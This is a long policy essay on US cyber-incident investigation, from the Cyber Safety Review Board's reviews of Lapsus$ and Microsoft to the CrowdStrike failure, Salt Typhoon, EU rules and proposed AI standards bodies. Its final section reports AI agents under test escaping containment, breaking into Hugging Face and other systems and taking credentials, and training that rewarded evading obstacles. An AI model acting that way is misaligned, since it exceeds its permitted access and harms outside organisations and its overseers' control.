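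The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023) concluded that most organisations needed something better than login codes sent by text message or voice call. Companies that used an app or a physical security key had resisted the attacks much better. The finding also exposed a weakness in cyber insurers' requirements, since a company could truthfully report that it used multifactor authentication and still rely on text messages.

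The board made ten recommendations. It wanted companies to adopt passwordless logins, phone companies to check identity more carefully before moving a number, and two federal regulators, the FCC and the FTC, to police SIM swapping. Silvers later credited the board's early reports with helping to bring about new FCC rules on mobile phones. This is how the NTSB's method is supposed to work, with an investigator finding the problem and a regulator writing the rule. The board's advice to companies had no such regulator behind it. The board's *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024) cited a new series of attacks in September 2023 as proof that the report had been timely, but the attacks also showed how little had changed in the first weeks after the report came out.

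Some of the companies that Lapsus$ had attacked declined to take part in the review, and the board repeated its request for subpoena power. Jeff Greene, who led the White House team that drafted the order and later served on the board, thinks the board should not have reviewed Lapsus$. He argued in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* (2025) that security companies had already written a lot about the group and that the government had nothing special to add.

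### The break-in at Microsoft

The third review was much more critical of a single company. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read email at 22 organisations and in more than 500 related personal accounts. Their victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

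As in the SolarWinds campaign, the hackers forged digital passes, but this time they signed them with one of Microsoft's own keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) traced their success to several failures:

- The key was too old. Microsoft had created it in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and stopped doing so in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. No automatic alert told the responsible staff that an old key was still active.
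- The key worked on the wrong accounts. It was only for consumer email, but a software error let it open the accounts of companies and governments too. With it, the hackers could get into almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service.
- Microsoft's systems accepted passes that Microsoft had never issued.
- Microsoft did not notice the break-in. The State Department did. Its security staff saw unusual activity on 15 June, and the next day an alert they had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi" went off several times. The alert used detailed records that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. The British victims did not have these records, which made it harder for investigators there to check what Microsoft told them.

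Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had got the key and could not confirm any. On 6 September 2023 it announced that they had probably taken it from a file created when a system crashed. The company soon realised it had no evidence that the key had ever been in such a file, and it admitted this to the board in November. But it did not correct its public statement until 12 March 2024, after repeated questions from the board. Microsoft had told the board that the errors were "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw could not judge their risk.

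The board concluded that the break-in "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It based this partly on a comparison with other cloud companies. Google, for example, kept a record of many of the passes it issued, so it could recognise a forgery, and changed its keys automatically where possible. Amazon's system did not use passes that a thief could reuse. Each of the main technical protections the board recommended was already in use at one or more large providers, so Microsoft could not easily argue that they were impractical.

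The report made 25 recommendations. The board wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to publish a reform plan with deadlines and hold senior managers to it. It advised the company to consider delaying new features until security had improved. It said cloud providers should give customers basic security records for free. The board also proposed that CISA check every year which recommended protections each of the government's major cloud providers was using, and publish the results, including any refusal to answer. This was the board's closest proposal to INPO's inspections, but the board could not require CISA to do it.

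### What changed at Microsoft

The report had an unusually strong effect for a document with no legal force. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told all employees to "do security" whenever it conflicted with another priority. In June 2024 the company's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft promised to carry out all the recommendations that applied to it, according to Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025).

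The best evidence for the board is that its investigation led Microsoft, one of the world's most powerful companies, to promise an overhaul without a fine or a court order. The board could question Microsoft's staff, compare the company's answers with its competitors' practices and notice when its public account was wrong. No customer could have done all this alone. The report also criticised top management in public, which put Microsoft's leaders under the kind of pressure that Zack Pate's letter had put on the directors of Philadelphia Electric. Unlike Philadelphia Electric, though, Microsoft had no regulator keeping its business closed while it made changes.

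The board deserves only part of the credit for Microsoft's reforms. Microsoft had started its reform programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, four months before the board finished its report, and had already begun to offer customers more security records without the extra charge. It was also under pressure from a second breach. In January 2024 it disclosed that Russian hackers had got into its corporate email, and it later admitted that they had also reached some of its source code.

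Evidence on the results is mixed. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Joyce (2024) saw "significant effort" at Microsoft to fix its basic security problems. Joyce had served on the board, so he knew the company's weaknesses well but also had an interest in the report's success. In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it now stored its signing keys in specialised hardware and replaced them automatically, which dealt with one direct cause of the break-in. But in July 2025 hackers, including Chinese state groups, broke into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, after the company's first fix for a flaw proved incomplete.

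The SharePoint attacks suggest that Microsoft's overhaul had not reached all its products. They do not show that the changes to its cloud had failed, because they affected software that customers ran on their own servers. INPO's inspectors return to check on progress, but the board never did, so the public has had to rely largely on Microsoft's own reports.

### Cooperation, competitors and timing

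Microsoft cooperated fully with the board, but it did not have to. Smith told the House committee he thought it was "a mistake" to let a company's competitors sit on a board that is reviewing it, and warned that this might make other companies less willing to cooperate.

Adkins and two other private-sector members had stepped aside from the Microsoft review. Three government members had also stepped aside, and their agencies sent replacements. Eight officials and four private-sector members took part. Dmitri Alperovitch, who replaced Adkins as deputy chair, had co-founded CrowdStrike, a security company that competes with Microsoft, though by then he ran a policy institute. Smith's complaint had some basis, but the conflict-of-interest rules had already removed the most obvious problem.

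Those rules also deprived the board of expertise. The people best able to judge a cloud company's security are employed by other cloud companies, and only a few cloud companies are large. INPO can borrow inspectors from other utilities because utilities historically did not compete with one another. The board instead had to interview Microsoft's competitors as witnesses.

The board's place within DHS also caused a problem for CISA, the DHS agency that helps companies during an attack and depends on what they choose to tell it. When the board began reviewing its fourth case, the Salt Typhoon intrusion by Chinese hackers into American telephone companies, some companies feared that CISA would share what they told it with the board. Greene, then a senior CISA official, spent weeks assuring them that it would not. He was astonished to find them more comfortable talking to the FBI and the National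 Security Agency, although both agencies also had seats on the board.

Reviews were also hard to time, because an intruder may still be inside a network when investigators arrive, whereas a plane crash is already over. Greene now thinks the board should wait until a company has contained the attack, so that a review does not distract the people fighting it. This is sensible, but it could delay some reviews for years. The board reviewed the Log4j event even though, as it wrote in 2022, the event was "not over".

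### The dismissal

On 20 January 2025, the day President Trump returned to office, acting homeland security secretary Benjamine Huffman issued a short memo ending the memberships of the department's advisory committees, including the CSRB. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* reported that the memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". The board's members were unpaid, so dismissing them would have saved little money. The Salt Typhoon review stopped before the board had published any findings.

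Four Democratic senators asked the department in May to appoint new members. Their letter argued that the dismissal had deprived the public of a full account of how the hackers got into the telephone networks (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Call on DHS to Prioritize Cybersecurity*, 2025). The letter also listed SolarWinds among the incidents the board had helped to explain, although Wyden, one of the signers, had complained that the board never reviewed that incident.

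Trump left in force the part of the order that created the board, so the board still formally exists, but it had no members in December 2026.

Brookings compared this with the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington in the second week of Trump's term. The NTSB began an investigation, and Brookings argued that the public would not have accepted a president shutting it down. A cyber intrusion leaves no visible wreckage, so a president can stop an investigation with much less political risk. The NTSB was also established by law, while the CSRB depended on an executive order and on a department whose leaders could dismiss its members.

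### Repair it or replace it

Greene would keep the board but change how it works. He wants clear rules that limit its cases to serious incidents nobody else can investigate as well. The board could add temporary voting members with relevant expertise, which would help when others had to step aside. Its staff would move out of CISA, perhaps to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. Between reviews, they would study trends and check whether anyone had followed earlier recommendations. He would also give the board a limited power to compel cooperation, with approval from officials outside it.

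The administration could make most of these repairs quickly because it could act alone, but subpoena power would need a law. In 2023 DHS had proposed a bill to make the board permanent, with staff, funding and limited subpoena power, but by mid-2024 no member of Congress had introduced it. As a partial substitute, Knake and colleagues suggested that regulators with existing authority over an industry, such as TSA over pipelines, might be able to order companies to cooperate with the board.

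According to the Jackson School of International Studies' *The Next Step in Federal Cybersecurity*, an earlier proposal by Knake, made in 2016, would have required companies in a federally backed cyber insurance programme to allow full investigations of their incidents. Like NEIL's terms for nuclear utilities, this would have made outside scrutiny a condition of cover.

Wheeler and Bellovin wanted an independent agency instead. Silvers replied that it would be very expensive, take years to build and draw scarce experts away from other parts of government. He also argued that members with current jobs in industry and government had up-to-date knowledge and could act on the board's advice.

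Silvers's point about cost was fair, and an agency would have produced nothing in time for Log4j. But the board's dismissal strengthened the case for independence. Greene's proposed changes would help a board that the administration wanted to keep. Moving its staff to the White House, however, would not protect it from a president who wanted to stop a review. The government could appoint a reformed board while Congress worked on a permanent one. Several bills introduced in 2026 took up the idea of a new board.

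### Investigation is not inspection

Even a permanent board with subpoena power would do only part of what INPO does:

| Question | CSRB | NTSB | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigates? | Part-time members from government and industry | Full-time professional investigators | INPO's own staff and experts from other utilities |
| Who inspects before an accident? | No one on the board's behalf | Regulators such as the Federal Aviation Administration | INPO, about every two years, alongside the NRC |
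| Who can compel companies? | No one; the board relied on cooperation | The NTSB can demand evidence, and regulators can order changes | INPO has no legal power, but NEIL can withdraw insurance and the NRC can close a plant |
| Who can abolish it? | The president, by revoking the order; DHS could also dismiss the members | Congress | The utilities that own and pay for it |

The NTSB can concentrate on accidents because other bodies inspect aircraft and airlines every day. Cloud companies face much less inspection. FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, relies on common security requirements, but the board found that these did not consistently include good practice in handling keys.

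An inspector from another cloud company might have helped in the Microsoft case. In 2022, before the hackers used the stolen key, the inspector could have asked how often Microsoft replaced its signing keys and learned that it had stopped replacing them. The board asked the same question more than a year later, after the hackers had read the ambassador's email.

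## Salt Typhoon, the CrowdStrike failure and the outages of November 2026

After NotPetya and SolarWinds, much of the public blame went to foreign hackers, and the companies they had attacked could present themselves as victims. If that were the main reason companies never founded an institute, a large failure that no hacker caused should have had a different result. CrowdStrike had such a failure in July 2024, while the Cyber Safety Review Board still had its members.

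### The CrowdStrike failure

Falcon, a security program made by the Texas company CrowdStrike, watches computers for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the innermost layer of Windows, where an error can stop the whole machine. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike sent its customers a file with instructions for recognising a hacking technique. The new rule compared 21 pieces of information, but the program supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the twenty-first, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike had a tool for checking such files, but an error in the tool let this one through.

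CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had gone to customers everywhere, because the company did not release such files in stages. Many crashed machines could not download the fix, so technicians had to repair them one at a time.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in cloud failures, put the direct losses of the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion and expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 per cent. This estimate comes from a model, as do the totals for NotPetya, but it puts the losses from an accident in the same range as those from the most expensive attacks.

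CrowdStrike investigated the failure itself, publishing a detailed technical account in August 2024 and hiring two outside firms to review its code. In September one of its executives apologised to a House subcommittee. The Department of Transportation opened an investigation into how Delta had treated its stranded passengers rather than into the failure itself. The Cyber Safety Review Board could have reviewed the failure. Hanson (2026) points out in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board's charter covered events that did serious harm, whether or not a hacker caused them. But none of the board's three reviews dealt with an accident, and its deputy chair, a co-founder of CrowdStrike, would have had to step aside from a review of the company.

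CrowdStrike's customers bore most of the cost. Delta put its loss at $500 million and sued, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract limited its liability to less than $10 million. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let Delta pursue most of its claims. CrowdStrike kept about 97 per cent of its existing subscription business in the months after the failure. Its shares fell about 11 per cent on the day, while those of SentinelOne, a competitor, rose about 8 per cent. One day's change in one rival's share price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not expect the failure to ruin the reputation of every security company.

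The most useful change came from Microsoft, which controls membership of its programme for antivirus makers. In 2025 it began requiring members to release updates gradually and monitor them for problems during the rollout. This would have confined the faulty file to a small share of CrowdStrike's customers. Microsoft had a strong interest in preventing another such failure because the public had seen Windows computers crash. The security companies had not set up a similar requirement among themselves.

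### Salt Typhoon and the telephone companies

Telephone companies are a better test of whether an industry will organise after an attack. They do similar work, buy much of the same equipment and pass calls to one another, so an engineer from one could easily judge another's network. In autumn 2024 the public learned that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese group, had broken into several of these companies. By the end of the year the White House had counted nine American victims.

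The Salt Typhoon hackers collected records of who had called whom, listened to some conversations and reached systems that carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps. They also took data from presidential campaigns. Anne Neuberger, then a senior White House official, said that at one carrier a single administrator's account had given the hackers access to more than 100,000 routers. Many of the weaknesses they exploited came from ordinary neglect, which inspectors are good at finding.

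No public body has finished an account of what went wrong. The Cyber Safety Review Board's inquiry ended when its members were dismissed in January 2025. Five days earlier, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had ruled that an existing wiretapping law required carriers to secure their networks, and had proposed that they certify each year that they had a plan to do so. In November 2025, under a new chairman, the FCC withdrew the ruling by two votes to one. The majority thought the ruling had misread the law, and pointed to voluntary steps that carriers had promised, such as faster patching and tighter access controls. The dissenting commissioner, Anna Gomez, objected that nobody could enforce those promises.

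The next attempt was a bill that Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Ted Cruz, a Republican, introduced in September 2026. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reports that it would set up a working group of carriers, suppliers, experts and agencies inside the Commerce Department's telecommunications office. The group would have 18 months to write best practices and would review them every two years or after a major incident. It would also create a certification process with independent assessors. Carriers would not have to follow the practices or seek certification.

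Cruz defended this approach by saying that "rigid federal mandates" quickly become outdated. The same objection helped defeat the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, and Warner and Cruz's bill is about as demanding as that act was after its sponsors removed the compulsory parts. Independent assessors would be an improvement on an information-sharing centre. But the carriers that most need inspection have the least reason to volunteer for it, unless a large customer such as the federal government refuses to buy from carriers without a certificate.

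Some officials told CyberScoop that public apathy had weakened the push for telecom security rules. This is plausible. The spying did not interrupt anyone's phone service, most customers never learned whether it had affected them, and those who worried had no obviously safer carrier to choose. The carriers shared a weakness but lost little money because of it, so they had no strong reason to pay for inspectors out of fear that another carrier would fail.

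### Six days in November 2026

On 12 November 2026 Microsoft's email service began to fail around the world and remained unreliable for most of a day. In its preliminary report, which Hanson summarises, Microsoft blamed a defect it had introduced in July while fixing its gateway servers. The defect did no visible harm until traffic surged while almost 14 per cent of capacity was out of service for another reason. At worst, more than 80 per cent of the servers stopped responding. Microsoft's load tests had missed the fault, partly because they concentrated on weaker hardware.

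The next afternoon, instability spread through 17 of the 22 centres from which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) directs aircraft between airports, and the government stopped departures across the country. Airlines and other operators cancelled about 12,500 flights, though the FAA says the stoppage did not directly cause all of them. The agency's first findings pointed to two sites that had flooded the system with data. At one of them, in El Dorado, Arkansas, the contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The FAA then switched off the same function on more than 60 other routers.

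Within the same six days, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed online banking there and at other large banks, and the National Security Agency's classified internal network went down during what the agency called routine maintenance. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the administration did not think the outages were a coordinated attack.

Clayton attributed the failures to a single cause. He said that defenders were using AI to find software flaws faster than ever, that institutions were hurrying to install the fixes, and that some systems were "not coming back as expected" (Greig and Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems*). Senator Warner also blamed the rush to patch. The institutions' own accounts only partly support this explanation. Microsoft's defect came from a fix, but that fix was four months old,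 and the FAA's trouble arose during the installation of a router.

Nobody could settle the question. Microsoft wrote its own report, the FAA investigated together with L3Harris, whose router was part of the problem, and the NSA issued a short statement. Hanson found no federal agency that had published an examination of the failures together. In *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026), Paul Rosenzweig called the institutions' explanations self-serving, "while perhaps accurate", and wished for an independent body to check them. His complaint holds even if nobody lied, because each institution could explain its own failure correctly and still miss a cause they shared.

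The political response was small for events that had grounded the country's aircraft. President Trump told reporters, "It's life, it's life", while some Americans were panic-buying at Costco (Tangermann, 2026, *Evidence Is Growing That the Massive Tech Outages Are Trump’s Fault*). On 19 November the White House named a new national cyber director to replace Sean Cairncross (Scripps News, 2026, *White House replaces Sean Cairncross as national cyber director amid widespread outages*). Like earlier plans, the one proposed by Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds called for the government to coordinate. They asked Clayton to bring together AI developers, security companies, infrastructure operators and federal agencies, and they wanted CISA to lead the adoption of AI tools that could find and fix flaws automatically.

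### What the accidents show about blame

The CrowdStrike failure is strong evidence that blaming hackers does not fully explain why the industry has no safety institute. The company was at fault and admitted it. Other security companies also ran software in the Windows kernel and could have made a similar mistake, but they did not set up a body to inspect one another's procedures for releasing updates.

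Blame may still matter when other conditions are in place. The security companies had no foreign culprit to blame, just as the nuclear utilities had none in 1979, but unlike the utilities, they could still win one another's customers and still faced no threat from a regulator.

The outages of November 2026 are weaker evidence for now. The utilities took about nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island to set up a working institute, and by early December only three weeks had passed since Microsoft's email failed. The four institutions are also unlikely to found an institute together, since they are a software company, an aviation agency, a bank and an intelligence agency. The banks are the best candidates among those affected, because JPMorgan's bug disrupted its competitors directly. But they already answer to federal regulators who examine their computer systems, so a new institute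 would have to find faults that those examiners miss.

In November the lack of an attacker seems to have made it easier to move on. Officials and executives reassured people that the outages were "not an attack", which was what most people were asking about. Lauren Zabierek, formerly of CISA, told Hanson that ruling out an attack was not enough, since "software doesn't have to be hacked to cause harm". A nuclear operator in 1979 could not have calmed people by announcing that there had been no sabotage, because they feared the reactor itself, whereas people are used to computers that stop working.

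### Two bills for a government board

By late November 2026, Congress had received two proposals for a new investigative body. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the first in September, after AI agents run by several developers had broken into outside computer systems. His bill would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three could come from one party. The board would have a technical staff of engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

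The board could subpoena witnesses, a power the Cyber Safety Review Board had repeatedly asked for. It would review break-ins by AI agents that affected federal systems or critical infrastructure, as well as near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight. Like the NTSB, it would not assign legal fault. But its main task is narrow, and an accident like CrowdStrike's would probably fall outside it.

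Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 17 November, during the outages. The bill would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board to determine the root causes of incidents and recommend ways to prevent similar ones. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the bill under a headline about the "series of tech outages", alongside proposals for safeguards on the government's own AI agents.

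The ROOT CAUSE board's weakest feature is that it would sit inside CISA, because companies might hesitate to confide in the agency, as they did during Salt Typhoon. CISA has also lost nearly 1,000 people, almost a third of its staff, since Trump took office, though its acting director planned to hire 300 (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). It has had no permanent director since January 2025.

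Markey's board would be more independent, and a law would protect either board better than an executive order protected the old one. Fixed terms are not a complete safeguard, since Trump dismissed the vice chairman of the NTSB in May 2025 even though its members serve fixed terms.

Both bills went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends on 3 January 2027. Robert Silvers, who chaired the old board, hopes the next Congress will take up the bipartisan one. He can expect some resistance. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, complained in 2025 that the old board lacked a proper safeguard against conflicts of interest. At a House hearing on 2 December 2026, Democrats signalled they wanted new rules for AI companies, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws, according to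 Johnson (2026) in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*. White, in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*, also reports that members suggested existing law might be enough.

Compared with INPO, either board would mainly help with outside examination, and only after an incident. Neither would be an industry body. Companies would not pay for either board, supply its inspectors or see one another's results before something went wrong.

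### Europe's binding rules

European governments gave up on voluntary measures earlier. Britain's experience with telephone companies contrasts most clearly with Salt Typhoon. In 2019 a government review concluded that the market gave British carriers too little reason to manage security risks well. Parliament passed the Telecommunications (Security) Act in 2021, before Salt Typhoon became public and without a disaster in Britain to prompt it. The Act imposes duties on carriers, and a detailed code of practice explains how to meet them. The regulator, Ofcom, can inspect carriers and fine them up to 10 per cent of their turnover.

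The European Union's first general cybersecurity law, the NIS Directive of 2016, applied to operators of essential services, but member states decided which companies it covered and enforced it unevenly. Its successor, NIS2, covers most medium and large organisations in 18 sectors. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to makers of software and connected devices, who previously faced few general security requirements.

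| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Highest fines | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 (EU) | Energy, transport, health, cloud services and 14 other sectors | Manage security risks; give a first warning of a serious incident within 24 hours | €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide turnover | Member states had to adopt it by October 2024 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU | Build in security; supply updates; report flaws that attackers are using | €15 million or 2.5 per cent of worldwide turnover | Reporting from 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
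| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Adds data centres, IT service companies and critical suppliers to existing rules | Manage security risks; give a first warning within 24 hours | £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover | Introduced in November 2025 |

NIS2 holds top management responsible more directly than any American rule outside a few regulated industries. Directors must approve their company's security measures and take training, and authorities can seek to suspend the chief executive of an essential company that refuses to correct its faults. NIS2 also counts any event that makes a service unavailable as an incident, so companies must report serious accidents as well as attacks.

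The Cyber Resilience Act makes the EU a gatekeeper for the software industry, which has lacked one more obviously than any other industry. Authorities can order an unsafe product off the European market. But most makers may assess their own products, and only the more sensitive kinds of product need an outside assessor.

EU member states have been slow to adopt NIS2. In May 2025, seven months after the deadline, the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not fully put it into national law. Germany's law took effect only that December. It is too early to tell whether the rules have reduced the number of serious incidents. They did not lead European companies to found an institute. Europe replaced voluntary measures with government supervision, as the United States did for pipelines, but across far more of the economy.

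### The cost of overlapping rules

Many American companies think this approach should be avoided. They object mainly that each agency writes its own rules, and that security staff fill in forms when they should be stopping attacks. The Internet Security Alliance's *A Zero Cost Path to American Cybersecurity* (2025) puts the waste at up to 40 per cent of companies' security budgets, or about $80 billion a year. It adds that some large companies report spending 70 per cent of their security staff's time on compliance.

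These figures come from a lobby group, and its claim that 76 per cent of cyber regulations contain duplication comes from its own AI-driven analysis. But the underlying complaint is sound. The Biden administration also made reducing the overlap a priority, and European officials have a similar problem. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single place where companies could report an incident under several laws at once.

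But overlap is a reason to consolidate the rules rather than abolish them. The alliance also says that no study has shown that cybersecurity regulations improve security. If so, this is partly because good data on incidents are scarce, and there is no better evidence for the voluntary programmes the alliance prefers. A strict industry institute could in principle reduce the overlap, since regulators might accept one good inspection in place of several forms, but the alliance did not propose such an institute.

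The alliance did recognise that CrowdStrike's failure had exposed a new kind of danger. It wrote that some products now have such a large share of their market that one mistake can spread through the economy, and that only the maker knows how large that share is and has no incentive to tell the government. It proposed widening the 2015 law that protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats, so that the law covered these weaknesses too.

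In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries asked Congress to extend that law's protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). A stopgap measure was keeping the protections in force until 11 December.

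## AI agents' break-ins and the AI companies' plan for a standards body, 2026

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. The best-documented break-in involved OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. That summer, OpenAI and its competitors Anthropic and Google also began planning a joint body to set safety standards for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The large software makers had never set up such a body for themselves, despite more than three decades of cyberattacks.

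### The break-ins

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws when they escaped the closed environment meant to contain them. *AI Agents Infiltrated Hugging Face Months Before Hack* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents began probing Hugging Face on 13 May, two months before the main attack. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its systems and downloaded four private collections of code, according to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026). Hugging Face had to rebuild about a third of its systems. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had also entered four other services, according to *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026).

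Hugging Face disclosed the break-in first. A few days later, on 21 July, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI admits its models hacked Hugging Face on their own*). By then more than two months had passed since the probing began, and OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an OpenAI team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call let the test continue. OpenAI published these details on 26 August and conceded that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response".

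In June an OpenAI agent also gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Australian government responded on 10 November by announcing six obligations for frontier AI developers. A law planned for early 2027 would create a regulator and require companies to report incidents quickly and let independent evaluators examine their models. The government has not yet set the penalties.

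In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during pre-release tests, according to Sabin.

These incidents were more like Three Mile Island than NotPetya or SolarWinds in that no foreign government or criminal gang had sent the agents, so the developers could not present themselves as victims. At least three developers had the same kind of failure within a few months. At OpenAI, much of the fault lay in how people ran the tests and responded to alarms, and the company also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings from their own staff months earlier, much as Maersk's management had left its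 IT staff's warnings unanswered. However, the known harm was much smaller than NotPetya's.

### A standards body modelled on FINRA

On 14 July, a week before OpenAI's admission, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and for signs of deception. Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The industry would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among developers.

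Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of US brokers. Brokerage firms fund FINRA, which writes rules for them, examines them, and can fine or expel them. The law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to belong to FINRA, and the SEC supervises it. FINRA is therefore closer to NERC, the electricity industry's standards body, than to INPO.

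Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested a government-run alternative about a month earlier, as SiliconANGLE noted. He wanted a federal agency like the one that oversees aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Hassabis's gentler proposal quickly won support. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among its backers. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had advised President Trump on AI and generally opposed regulating technology, thought it better than direct government regulation.

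For a while, the government seemed likely to take part. On 17 July Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan for a similar body, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The body would have answered to the SEC. A draft executive order later failed to win enough support inside the administration.

Meanwhile, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun discussing a standards body of their own. Hassabis's essay prompted the talks, according to KZTV's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026), which drew on CNN's reporting. OpenAI confirmed the talks on 15 September. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to go ahead without government oversight.

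The three companies tentatively called their body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) also reported that the body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The founders had considered several well-known people for chief executive. The body had not launched by early December.

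### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September President Trump hosted the leaders of the main AI companies at the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump, who prefers to call AI "super intelligence", published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*).

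The one-page document commits the companies to four layers of protection, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) lists as controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The text leaves room for later laws.

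The Joint Commitment is separate from the planned Standards Authority and has more members, including Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had reportedly advised Trump against a standards body. But it is a set of promises, and each company is responsible for keeping its own. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed it as a voluntary path toward self-regulation but thought it left some questions unanswered.

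In December, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others made another pledge, agreeing to ten Dumfries House Principles, named after the Scottish house where King Charles III had invited them to meet (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). Technology companies had also signed principles in response to NotPetya, but those did not lead to inspections of the signatories.

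### What prompted the plan

The order of events in September made it easy to assume that a resignation had started the talks on a standards body. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in the second week of the month, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". On 12 September, Amodei called for slower development and for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing. Within three days, the press had reported the talks and OpenAI had confirmed them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

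But The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported that the three companies had been holding talks before Amodei's call. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) also placed the talks before that week's alarm. Coxon's resignation therefore did not produce the plan, though it may have encouraged the companies to speak about it in public.

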